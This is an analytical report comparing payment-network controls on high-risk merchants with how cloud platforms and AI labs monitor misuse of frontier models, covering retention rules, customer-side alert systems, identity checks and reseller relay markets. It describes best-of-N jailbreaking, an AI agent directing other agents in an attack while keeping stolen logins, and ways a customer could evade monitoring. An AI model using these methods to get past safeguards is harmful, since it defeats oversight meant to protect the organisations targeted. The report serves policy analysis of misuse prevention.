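Mastercard keeps a shared list called MATCH (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants) to keep merchants from losing one account and opening another the next day. An acquirer or processor that terminates a merchant for cause must add the merchant to the list, and every acquirer or processor must check the list before taking on a new client. They routinely reject listed merchants, so a listing is a far heavier penalty than a fee of $8 per dispute.

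Businesses can be listed for bankruptcy as well as fraud, so the list can include honest businesses that failed alongside scams. Each listing is tied to a named business and its owners, so a scammer with a new company and a hired director may look like a new customer.

### Whether cutting off payments stops the sellers

The best evidence comes from *Click Trajectories* (2011), in which Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software from the email to the bank. Over three months in 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites and grouped them by sales organisation. They then attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorised 76 and settled 56, and the researchers used the transaction records to identify the acquirers, the banks that process card payments for merchants.

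Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Sellers could replace a blocked web address or server quickly and cheaply, but a new acquiring bank took longer to find and cost more to set up.

Levchenko and colleagues weighted the 95% figure by spam volume, so a few prolific sellers account for most of it. They also measured how concentrated the banks were at only one point in time. They didn't close any accounts, so they couldn't show whether the sellers would find new banks.

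McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied that question in *Priceless* by making repeated test purchases from counterfeit drug and software sellers over two years and recording which bank processed each one. Brand owners were also making purchases during that period and complaining to the card networks about the accounts that took the payments, so the researchers could compare which banks the sellers used before and after a complaint.

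Complaints got accounts closed, and sellers had trouble replacing them. Some organisations shut down or stopped selling the brands whose owners complained. One spammer wrote on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm", and that with some sellers you were lucky if half the orders went through. Others began turning away orders that looked like test purchases or asking customers for proof of identity, which also lost them real sales.

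This is strong evidence that pressure on banks can disrupt a business that needs a steady flow of card payments. It isn't a controlled experiment, though, because Visa was tightening its rules for online pharmacies at around the same time. The results also depended on a brand owner willing to buy the goods, trace the bank and keep complaining, and often nobody will do that when the victims are scattered individuals.

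### How one scam kept its accounts

The Nuvei case shows what can happen when an acquirer would rather keep a customer than drop it. The details below are the FTC's allegations, which Nuvei settled in September 2026.

Nuvei processed payments for Reimage, a company whose pop-ups told people that their computers had viruses. Victims bought repair software for $30 to $60 and then called a support line, where salespeople claimed to find more problems and sold them plans for roughly $300 to $500. Nuvei's written policy prohibited merchants that sold antivirus software through inaccurate advertisements, but its chief operating officer wanted Reimage's accounts opened quickly and wrote that "KYC can follow later on", referring to the know-your-customer check.

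Reimage's chargeback rate was above 1% in 57 of the 60 months from January 2018 to December 2022, and between 4% and 9% in many of them. Nuvei kept most of these chargebacks from triggering the networks' programmes by load balancing, or spreading one merchant's sales over several accounts so that each stays below the minimum count. When an employee worried about the chargebacks, the head of risk management answered that Nuvei would "split their traffic with more banks". Nuvei also advised Reimage to refund angry customers before their disputes went through.

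The networks caught some of this activity. In January 2019 Mastercard audited Nuvei's merchants and flagged 82 accounts, including at least 20 suspected of load balancing and 18 of using shell companies. Mastercard labelled Reimage a "scam", but Nuvei asked Reimage for an explanation and continued to do business with it.

In early 2020, a Microsoft investigator bought Reimage's software on a computer that Microsoft's antivirus program had just found clean. Reimage's agent still claimed to find serious problems on it. Microsoft sent its report to Visa, which sent Nuvei a violation notice. Several of Nuvei's risk staff were alarmed, and the global head of risk and underwriting advised terminating Reimage. The chief operating officer called it a "very stable account" and told staff to help Reimage write a reply. Visa rejected the reply and imposed a €25,000 fine.

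Nuvei took that fine out of Reimage's sales proceeds. Between the arrival of Microsoft's report and Reimage's closure in 2023, Nuvei processed another 115,000 sales for it, worth more than $9.5 million. Penalties are passed down the chain so that the wrongdoer pays, but here that meant the acquirer paid nothing and kept earning fees. A fine can't change an acquirer's behaviour if the acquirer can bill all of it to a merchant that is still making money.

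The failure was therefore mostly in punishing the scam. Buyers complained, Microsoft investigated, Mastercard flagged the merchant and Nuvei's own underwriters recognised the scam. But the company that decided whether to close the account profited from keeping it open, and neither network forced it to act. Reimage stopped only after it learned of the FTC's investigation.

Visa's newer programme might not have caught Reimage as a merchant either. In September 2021 Nuvei's head of risk management reported 1,108 chargebacks for the year on Reimage's account at Nuvei, out of 12,934 sales. A merchant now needs 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a single month to be caught by the programme. Pooling an acquirer's merchants into one ratio counters load balancing within that acquirer, because moving sales between its accounts doesn't change the ratio. But it doesn't help when a scam spreads its sales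 over several acquirers, and Nuvei also ran Reimage's sales through accounts at other banks.

### Sales through someone else's account

A merchant that can't get an account might use another company's. The networks prohibit this practice, known as credit card laundering or transaction laundering, because it defeats every check that depends on knowing who the seller is.

Humboldt Merchant Services, a payment processor for businesses that other processors turn down, agreed in September 2026 to pay $12 million over accounts that were fronts for companies that billed people without permission. From 2021 to 2023, over a thousand fake merchants ran roughly $100 million in payments through Humboldt, according to the FTC lawsuit described by Payments Dive. That averages about $100,000 per account over the period, so each could pass for a small shop. The FTC's *Humboldt Merchant Services* names Legion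 Media, which the agency shut down in 2024, as one of the companies behind the accounts. Humboldt admitted no wrongdoing and said the events happened under its former leadership.

Reimage sold through "merchants of record", companies that sell other companies' products under their own names, handle the payments and pass on the money. Buyers and banks then see the reseller's name on the statement. This form of disguise is harder to judge because many honest software firms use the same arrangement. When buyers complained to Nuvei's own merchant of record, it told them that it was only a payment company and that they should contact Reimage. After Mastercard flagged Reimage's Nuvei account for excessive chargebacks in 2021, Reimage moved much of its business to Paddle, a British merchant of record, and a third processor, BlueSnap. The FTC (2025) announced that Paddle had agreed to pay $5 million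 and accept a permanent ban on processing payments for tech-support telemarketers.

The sums in these settlements may be too small to deter. Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million in redress, after processing more than $30 million for Reimage, according to the FTC. If Nuvei charged Reimage an illustrative 5%, it would have earned about $1.5 million, roughly a third of the settlement. At those amounts, a processor that expected to be caught less than about 30% of the time would still profit on average. The settlement also covered Nuvei's dealings with other merchants, so the penalty for its work with Reimage alone was less than $4.85 million.

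Processors don't always obey court orders either. National Law Review reports that a court imposed $6.5 million in sanctions on the processor Cliq for breaking a 2015 order, partly because it had kept processing payments for merchants with high chargebacks without investigating them. The court refused the FTC's requests to have a receiver take over the company and to permanently ban its executives from working in payments.

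In September 2026, Ferguson and Meador (2026), in *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, said for the first time that the FTC must prove fault in these cases, meaning that a processor knew, should have known or deliberately avoided knowing about a merchant's wrongdoing. They rejected strict liability, arguing that it would make processors turn away legitimate businesses. The card networks' rules help set the standard of care, because the FTC will treat a processor that neglects the checks they require as knowing whatever those checks would have uncovered.

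Their warning about strict liability is probably too strong for liability limited to the price of a sale. Acquirers already refund successful chargebacks whether or not they were at fault, and small merchants still get accounts. The warning is more convincing for larger penalties, which an acquirer can't predict or cover with a reserve.

### Lawful sellers who lose access

The networks' power over banks also affects people whose sales are legal, most clearly those who sell adult content. Mastercard allows adult content, with extra conditions, as one of several specialty categories. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026) lists Mastercard's charges for specialty merchants as $1,000 a year, plus two cents and 0.1% on each sale. A business making 10,000 sales of $20 a year would owe $1,400, or 0.7% of its revenue. An artist making 200 sales at the same price would owe $1,008, or about 25%. Small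 sellers therefore have good reason to use a marketplace, but they then depend on the marketplace keeping its payment processor.

Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models and generating images with them, lost card payments in May 2025. Civitai said its processor withdrew because the site wouldn't remove all sexual content, even though that content was legal and moderated. The site had already tightened its rules that spring under pressure from payment companies, and in May it also banned content depicting real people. People had used models from the site to make sexual images of real people without their consent, but the processor's demand also covered lawful material.

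In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop processing for Steam and itch.io because the stores sold games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. Valve, which owns Steam, then banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many adult games. Later that month itch.io hid all its adult content from search and browsing while it reviewed what it hosted. It restored free adult games about a week later, but paid ones remained a problem because Stripe, its payment processor, said its own banking partners kept it from supporting sexually explicit content.

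Valve said that the bank handling PayPal payments in some currencies had stopped processing Steam purchases because of content on the store. Customers paying in those currencies could no longer use PayPal on Steam for any game, including games without the content at issue, such as a football simulator.

Both networks denied choosing what the stores could sell. Mastercard said in August 2025 that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites, and that it allows all lawful purchases. It also said merchants need controls to keep out unlawful purchases, including illegal adult content. Visa said it makes no moral judgements about legal purchases and can't see which goods a payment is for. It said it does require extra safeguards from banks serving merchants with a higher risk of illegal activity.

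Valve disputed Mastercard's account. It said its payment processors had rejected its policy of selling games that are legal to distribute, and had cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. That rule prohibits illegal sales and sales that Mastercard, "in its sole discretion", thinks may damage its reputation.

The two accounts are compatible. A bank can fear a fine over a game that Mastercard never reviewed, and a bank that can't tell what counts as "brand damage" will tend to refuse anything that might. Nobody in the chain then has to take responsibility for the decision, since the processor can cite the bank, the bank can cite the network's rule, and the network can say it never named a game. Valve had no contract under which it could appeal to Mastercard. It said it had asked to speak to Mastercard directly, but that Mastercard dealt only with the processors and their banks.

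## How cloud platforms monitor the models they sell

A cloud platform can monitor how its product is used more closely than Visa, which says it can't see which goods a payment is for. The platform runs the model, so every prompt and answer passes through its computers. How much of that text it stores, and who may read it, depends on what it has promised its customers and what the lab demands. Amazon Bedrock used to store almost none of it for Claude. Since June 2026, the default for Anthropic's strongest models has been to store all of it for 30 days, and the rules on who may read it have already changed twice.

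### Bedrock before June 2026

AWS describes Bedrock's security model as "zero operator access", meaning that its staff don't see what customers send. Bedrock stored nothing from the Claude models of the time after answering a request, and it passed no prompts or outputs to the labs. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, Bedrock passed customers' procurement and legal reviews because of this guarantee.

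The same rules still cover older Claude models on Bedrock, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Customers choose a retention setting for each AWS Region, and each model has a minimum setting. If a model's minimum is zero retention, AWS stores nothing from it, even when the customer has agreed to more. The main exception is suspected child sexual abuse material in images, which AWS may store, review and report to the authorities.

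The price of this arrangement is that AWS can't look for patterns across requests.

### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and only selected customers can use it. Anthropic classed both as Covered Models, its term for models whose capabilities create enough risk to need extra safeguards. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models, the Fable and Mythos versions of 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

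For these models, Anthropic required every platform to store all prompts and outputs for 30 days. Users of its consumer apps saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected businesses that had zero data retention, either directly from Anthropic or through a cloud platform.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success. A check that looks at each request alone would treat the successful one as harmless.

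That example doesn't quite justify storing the text, though. Under its ordinary zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that label requests as harmful or not. Nearly 300 flagged requests from one account would probably stand out in those results without the prompts.

The case for retention is stronger for campaigns whose individual requests look innocent. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations that Anthropic reported in September. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions. Even 30 days of stored text is a short window for catching a state agency, which can wait six weeks between steps.

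AWS and Anthropic gave different accounts of where the stored text would go. In its launch post, AWS told customers to turn on the provider_data_share setting and warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Anthropic told Bedrock customers on its help page that retained data would stay in their AWS environment. In a separate notice that month, AWS (2026) also wrote that Bedrock keeps customers' data within AWS.

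Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, suggested that both accounts could be true if the text stayed on AWS's machines and Anthropic's software and approved reviewers read it there. Farris complained that neither company had given a clear written answer. AWS now says the old setting doesn't share anything with labs "today", which doesn't settle what happened in June. The first period lasted only three days because AWS withdrew both models on June 12, at Anthropic's request, to comply with a US export-control directive. Fable 5 later returned with the 30-day rule still in place.

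### What customers objected to

Many businesses had bought Claude through Bedrock so that Anthropic wouldn't see their data. Farris argued that without that separation, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

Customers also faced a legal burden. A company that lets another firm read personal data may have to amend its contracts, update its list of firms that handle the data, and recheck its legal basis for processing it. American hospitals need a formal agreement with any outside company that handles patient records for them. InfoQ quoted a Reddit user with health data who had such an agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic. A German practitioner called the new rule a "deal breaker". These are individual comments, and Anthropic's later retreat is better evidence of how widely customers shared these concerns.

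Farris was just as critical of the launch itself. AWS gave security teams no notice, and anyone with a suitable access key could turn on sharing for a whole account. The change also appeared under a different log source from the rest of Bedrock's activity, so existing security tools could miss it. AWS had designed a control that let a company block the setting everywhere, but published the instructions only after the launch. AWS could have avoided these problems without giving up retention.

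Farris also objected that stored text would be subject to the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that a US company holds abroad. This is a fair objection to storing the text at all, but a weaker one to storing it with Anthropic in particular, because AWS is also an American company and would face the same demands.

Some of the alarm came from confusing safety monitoring with training. Anthropic says it has never trained models on business customers' data without their permission. But a law firm that accepts this may still be unable to let outsiders read a client's privileged documents for any purpose, including safety monitoring.

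### Amazon takes over the reading

The rule on Bedrock had changed by the start of September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. AWS told customers in its launch post that Amazon staff would do the human review and that the text would stay within AWS (reprinted by HKU SPACE, the University of Hong Kong's continuing education school, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*). According to ConductAtlas, on September 2 AWS also removed from its service terms a reference to an agreement on data transfers to Anthropic.

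AWS's *Data retention* currently requires customers to choose a setting called aws_review before using any version of Fable, or their requests fail. AWS then stores every prompt and output for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on them. If a check flags something, AWS staff may read it. Anthropic doesn't receive the text. AWS says it reviews content only for models whose labs require human review as a condition of access.

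The lab therefore requires the platform to monitor for misuse with its own staff, much as a card network requires an acquirer to investigate its merchants. But Mastercard could audit Nuvei's merchants and reach its own view of Reimage, whereas AWS's pages on retention and abuse detection describe no similar check by Anthropic on AWS's reviewers. If AWS reports few violations, Anthropic can't easily tell whether the customers behaved well or the reviewers were careless.

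The companies' accounts still differ slightly on how long the text is stored. Anthropic requires storage for "at least 30 days", while AWS promises to keep the text for "up to 30 days". This may be loose drafting, but a customer trying to prove when its data is deleted would want to know which is right.

AWS monitors OpenAI's models on Bedrock less closely. For most of them, it stores only traffic a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and describes only automated checks on that traffic. This exposes far less of an honest customer's work, but it would probably miss a campaign like the invented news sites, because the classifier may not flag any of the individual articles.

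### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Having AWS rather than Anthropic read prompts avoided involving another company, but an outsider could still read a bank's or hospital's prompts. On September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to address this. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped design it. They generally accepted the reasons for data retention, but many in regulated industries found it hard to use a model that required it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the announcement as a retreat after pushback from businesses.

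The public beta opened to eligible customers on November 23, as Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reports. Suppose a thief steals a bank engineer's access key and uses Claude to probe the bank's systems over several days, with each request worded as routine maintenance. With every option switched on, the system works like this:

1. The bank keeps the prompts and outputs in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys.
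2. Automated systems read a rolling window of that traffic and compare requests across sessions and accounts. They look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen keys.
3. When the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The bank can collect it from its own storage or feed it into its existing security software.
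4. The bank's security staff open the flagged transcripts, decide whether the alarm is right and report back to Anthropic.

No employee of Anthropic or the cloud platform is allowed to read the text. But the bank's encryption keys don't hide it from the monitoring software, which has to read the text to analyse it. The bank still trusts whoever runs that software to let nothing else out.

Anthropic operates the safeguards for customers who buy Claude on its own platform. For customers who buy it through Bedrock or use the version that Google manages, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment, Pogorelec reports. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

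Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for their own storage and lose some features. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that a customer using the system directly with Anthropic can't submit new batch jobs. With Covered Models, a customer with its own encryption key also can't use structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed data format.

Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with full zero data retention for their internal business applications. On Bedrock, that offer runs until December 31, 2026. For up to four months, neither Anthropic nor AWS would have had stored text from these customers to search for patterns. Anthropic evidently considered this risk acceptable for established companies, which makes it harder to argue that retention was necessary for them in June.

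AWS also now shares the job of handling exemptions with Anthropic. In an earlier version of its retention rules, AWS told customers that Anthropic managed their eligibility for zero retention and directed them to contact Anthropic. In the current version, it tells them to contact AWS, which assesses requests together with Anthropic.

### If the customer ignores the alert

The system works best when the customer is the victim. In the example, the bank wants to catch the thief more than Anthropic does, and it can ask the engineer whether the requests were genuine. A company has the same advantages when an employee misuses a model against the company's wishes. A bank's staff also know which odd requests are part of someone's job, so they should clear false alarms faster than AWS staff would.

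It is less clear what happens if the bank's security team never opens the Safety Case, because neither Anthropic's announcement nor its *Covered Models* page sets a deadline for responding or a penalty for not responding. The nearest rule, in *Covered Models*, is that Anthropic may withdraw its temporary zero-retention offer in response to misuse. The page also states that Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. On Bedrock, AWS can suspend a customer that doesn't answer its questions about suspected violations, and it could presumably treat an ignored Safety Case as a reason to ask. A customer that does nothing therefore risks losing access, but it can't tell from these rules how long it has to respond.

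The system is much weaker when the customer is the wrongdoer. A company using Claude to commit fraud would receive a warning about suspicious activity. It could then change its methods and report a false alarm, and nobody at Anthropic or AWS could open the transcripts to check. The company would be judging its own conduct, which is a more direct conflict of interest than Nuvei had in judging a client that paid it.

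The two remaining protections are real-time classifiers and eligibility requirements. The classifiers still examine each request, so the company can't openly ask for the worst things. The eligibility requirements should keep out most criminals, since a newly registered fraud ring can't easily pass for a major bank, but they don't help if an established company's own management approved the misuse.

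The gap would narrow if the software's operator could see how many Safety Cases each customer received and how the customer closed them. The operator could then notice, without reading any prompts, that a customer had dismissed 40 alarms in a row.

### OpenAI's scheme

OpenAI chose to receive that kind of information. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on August 19, 2026, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. As with Anthropic's system, the customer can keep its prompts and outputs on infrastructure it controls while software looks for patterns across them. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the prompts and outputs encrypted under the customer's keys.

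The main difference is that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to take action. OpenAI's staff don't see the prompts unless the customer shares them, for instance to appeal. Customers therefore can't keep an alert from OpenAI by ignoring it, and they have a reason to share the prompts if these would clear them.

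OpenAI has also published what it may do when an alert isn't enough. By default, it stores monitoring logs, which may include prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days, though approved customers can have their content excluded. OpenAI reserves the right to remove that exemption for a particular customer and model if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Under a milder measure, OpenAI stores encrypted text on its systems, and no one reviews it unless the law requires a review.

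OpenAI must warn the customer in writing before taking either step. The warning protects honest customers from secret surveillance, but it also gives dishonest ones time to stop or leave before OpenAI starts storing anything. The misuse might then end on OpenAI's service without producing the evidence needed to stop it elsewhere.

Both labs were also competing for the same customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule, and Anthropic announced its own alternative less than two weeks later. Anthropic had been consulting customers before OpenAI's announcement, so competition from that plan can't fully explain the alternative. Still, a lab that demands intrusive monitoring risks losing business to one that doesn't. So far this pressure has mostly changed who may read the text, and both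 labs have kept the automated analysis.

### Google and Microsoft

Customers can buy Claude on Google's platform as a service managed by either Google or Anthropic. If Google manages it, Google processes the data, and stored text from Covered Models stays in Google's cloud. If Anthropic manages it, Anthropic processes the data under the same retention policy as its own API.

Microsoft does less of the monitoring for Claude. Customers reach Claude in Microsoft Foundry through an Azure subscription, but Anthropic is the data processor. It handles the traffic, as it does on Claude Platform on AWS. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a Foundry customer with zero data retention has to create a separate Azure subscription to use Covered Models.

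The two cloud companies do monitor other models they sell. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI's models on Azure described automated systems that looked for repeated abuse. Microsoft could store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for this purpose. Authorised employees could read flagged material, but OpenAI did not receive it. Google's documentation that year for its Gemini models described automated classifiers that looked for violations. Google could log suspicious prompts, and authorised employees could assess them and contact the customer. Both companies could suspend a customer for severe or repeated abuse.

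The platforms' monitoring exemptions covered much of the business a large customer might bring. Microsoft let approved customers turn off storage and human review. Google logged prompts only for customers on its standard cloud terms, and those customers could apply for an exception. These rules left the least oversight over large organisations with negotiating power, which are also the ones a platform can identify most easily. That tradeoff is reasonable for preventing anonymous fraud, but it does little about misuse by a powerful customer the platform knows well.

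The table compares the main arrangements. The rows for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's platform and Google's models on its own platform are based on the 2025 documentation. Some entries on suspension are inferred from which company holds the account.

| Service | Who stores traffic | Who runs automated checks | Who may read flagged text | Who can suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Claude models on Bedrock | No one | AWS | No one, apart from suspected child abuse images | AWS |
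| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only | AWS | Automated review only | AWS |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS, all traffic | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock or managed by Google, with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Cloud platform | Customer | Cloud platform |
| Claude Fable in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, all traffic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or Microsoft |
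| OpenAI models sold by Microsoft | Microsoft, unless exempt | Microsoft | Microsoft, unless exempt | Microsoft |
| Gemini on Google's platform | Google, suspicious prompts unless exempt | Google | Google, unless exempt | Google |
| OpenAI's own API, with Private Safety Processing | Customer | OpenAI | Customer, or OpenAI if the customer shares it | OpenAI |

A customer that uses several models can be monitored by several companies. If a company on Foundry drafts phishing emails with an OpenAI model and writes the fake login page with Claude, Microsoft may see the emails and Anthropic the login page. Storing these records for 30 days doesn't help unless the two companies compare them.

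### What Microsoft could not see

In 2025 Microsoft learned from press reports that one of its best-known customers was apparently breaking its rules. The case mostly concerned stored phone calls, not prompts to a language model, but it shows how much a cloud platform can miss when it has promised not to look at a customer's content.

Microsoft had already investigated earlier reports about the Israeli military's use of its technology. In May 2025, it announced that reviews by its own staff and an outside firm had found no evidence that its cloud and AI services had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

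That August the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew outlet *Local Call*, reported that the Israeli intelligence agency Unit 8200 had been using Azure since 2022 to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened another review, because its standard terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

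On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including emails, financial statements and information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, and had not looked at the ministry's content. Smith also thanked the *Guardian* for reporting information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

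Microsoft therefore had useful evidence all along, but it could tell little from that evidence until someone outside the company explained what was in the storage, because a large and growing archive could hold phone calls, satellite images or ordinary backups. Three years earlier, business records had not been enough to raise the allegation that they later supported once journalists had made it.

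The 30-day rule for Claude wouldn't have fixed this, because it covers what a customer sends to a model, not the files in the customer's cloud storage. Sending alerts to the customer wouldn't have fixed it either, because if a system like Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had been monitoring for mass surveillance, it would have sent its warning about Unit 8200 to the unit itself.

Microsoft could cut off the services without accessing the recordings, but it couldn't stop Unit 8200 from moving them elsewhere. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

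## How customers are identified, and how resale defeats the check

Microsoft knew that Unit 8200 was its customer but couldn't see what the unit was storing. By contrast, a lab dealing with a relay may be able to read every prompt, but the account isn't in the name of the person sending them. Customer checks are supposed to prevent this, but resale gets around most of them.

### What labs and cloud platforms ask for

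Know-your-customer checks vary widely in how much information they require. An American bank opening an account for a company must verify the company's identity and, generally, identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it. Opening an AI account often requires much less. AWS has billing details for the developer of the insurance tool, but those don't establish who controls the company or what it wants the model for.

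Labs check customers more closely when a model is especially capable or a type of account attracts fraud. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. Anthropic offers Mythos only to customers it has selected. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most.

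Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent is therefore barred even if all its staff work in Singapore. Its prompts and payment card wouldn't reveal its ownership, so someone has to check the shareholder records, and check them again whenever the ownership changes. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly criticizes government controls because restrictions on named companies and countries stay fixed while corporate structures change.

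### The customer's customer

All these checks identify only whoever signs the contract. In the insurance example this does little harm. AWS knows the developer, the developer knows the insurer, and the insurer hired the claims handler, so an investigator could follow the contracts down to one person. The investigator can't do that when a company in the middle hides its customers or never asks who they are.

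That company can be a legitimate business. Lenhard (2026), in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, describes brokers who buy unused AI credits from start-ups and resell them. One broker told Lenhard that its account could spend $100,000 a day. A start-up that sells its credits has real founders and a real office, so it would pass even a bank's check. After the sale, the requests made in its name come from a stranger, much as Humboldt's accounts carried payments for sellers the bank never saw.

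A lab can require its customers to identify their own customers, but then it depends on the least careful company in the chain. It could instead ask to see the customer lists. Honest app developers have good reason to object, because the lab may sell a competing product.

### Cloud companies as record keepers

The best-known academic proposals for compulsory checks concern customers who rent chips, not customers who buy a model's answers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the US government should make cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, keep records, and report high-risk customers. They thought this could be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer uses and suspend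 access at any time. They wanted an adjustable threshold so that the checks would affect few other customers.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) give cloud companies four jobs: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. They argue that much of the verifying wouldn't require reading anyone's data. Cloud companies already have most of the information that can show whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing it has used.

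A threshold designed for training would miss someone who only buys answers. Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, can begin with ordinary API requests. Suppose a campaign sends 16 million of them, with 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each exchange, to a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At about two operations per parameter, the total is:

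16 million × 1,000 × 2 × 100 billion ≈ 3 × 10²¹ operations

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for general-purpose models at 10²⁶ operations, about 30,000 times what the campaign used. If each exchange were 100 times longer, the campaign would still be about 300 times too small to report. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many ordinary businesses.

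### American proposals on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud infrastructure companies to identify their foreign customers and those customers' owners, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same for their own customers. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, the 2023 order, in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

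The other order, which Trump signed in January 2021, covers services on which customers can run software they choose. That clearly includes rented servers but may not include paid access to a model that someone else runs, so a final rule might have missed most of the accounts that relays use.

In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP called restrictions on using controlled chips through the cloud "non-existent" and cited reports that ByteDance was using a cloud company in Malaysia to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia chips. The committee wants the Commerce Department to require a licence for cloud access to controlled chips. It also urges Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved in January 2026. The act would let the department restrict cloud access as it restricts exports, but the department would still have to write the rules.

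The committee would also treat remote access to a model's capabilities as equivalent to an export. That could bring ordinary API accounts under export law, and sellers would then need to know who is using each account.

### Why everyone lost Fable 5

When sellers don't have that information, an export order can cut off every customer from a model, as happened on Bedrock in June 2026. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic shut them down. InfoQ reports that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users, including American companies. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

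The most likely explanation for such a broad cut-off is that nobody could make a narrower one quickly. Export rules depend on who receives the technology, and American law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. AWS knows which company holds an account but not the nationalities of the thousand claims handlers who use it, and Anthropic knows even less about them. A seller in that position can be sure of complying only by switching the model off for everyone.

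Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that criticised the government's part in the episode. Rozenshtein argued that the United States has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national security asset, but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it.

Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock with the 30-day storage rule still in place. Stored prompts can help detect misuse, but they don't identify who made a request. A similar order could easily have the same result.

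### A market that advertises openly

Honest customers lost access that June while resellers were selling Claude on a large scale to people Anthropic had barred. In one office building in Beijing's Haidian district, six of about 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, reports that such resellers advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. They forward each request through accounts registered abroad.

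*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a relay market with four layers, from the merchants who supply accounts down to the developers who buy cheap access. Lenhard tracked 49 relays and found median discounts of up to 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $63).

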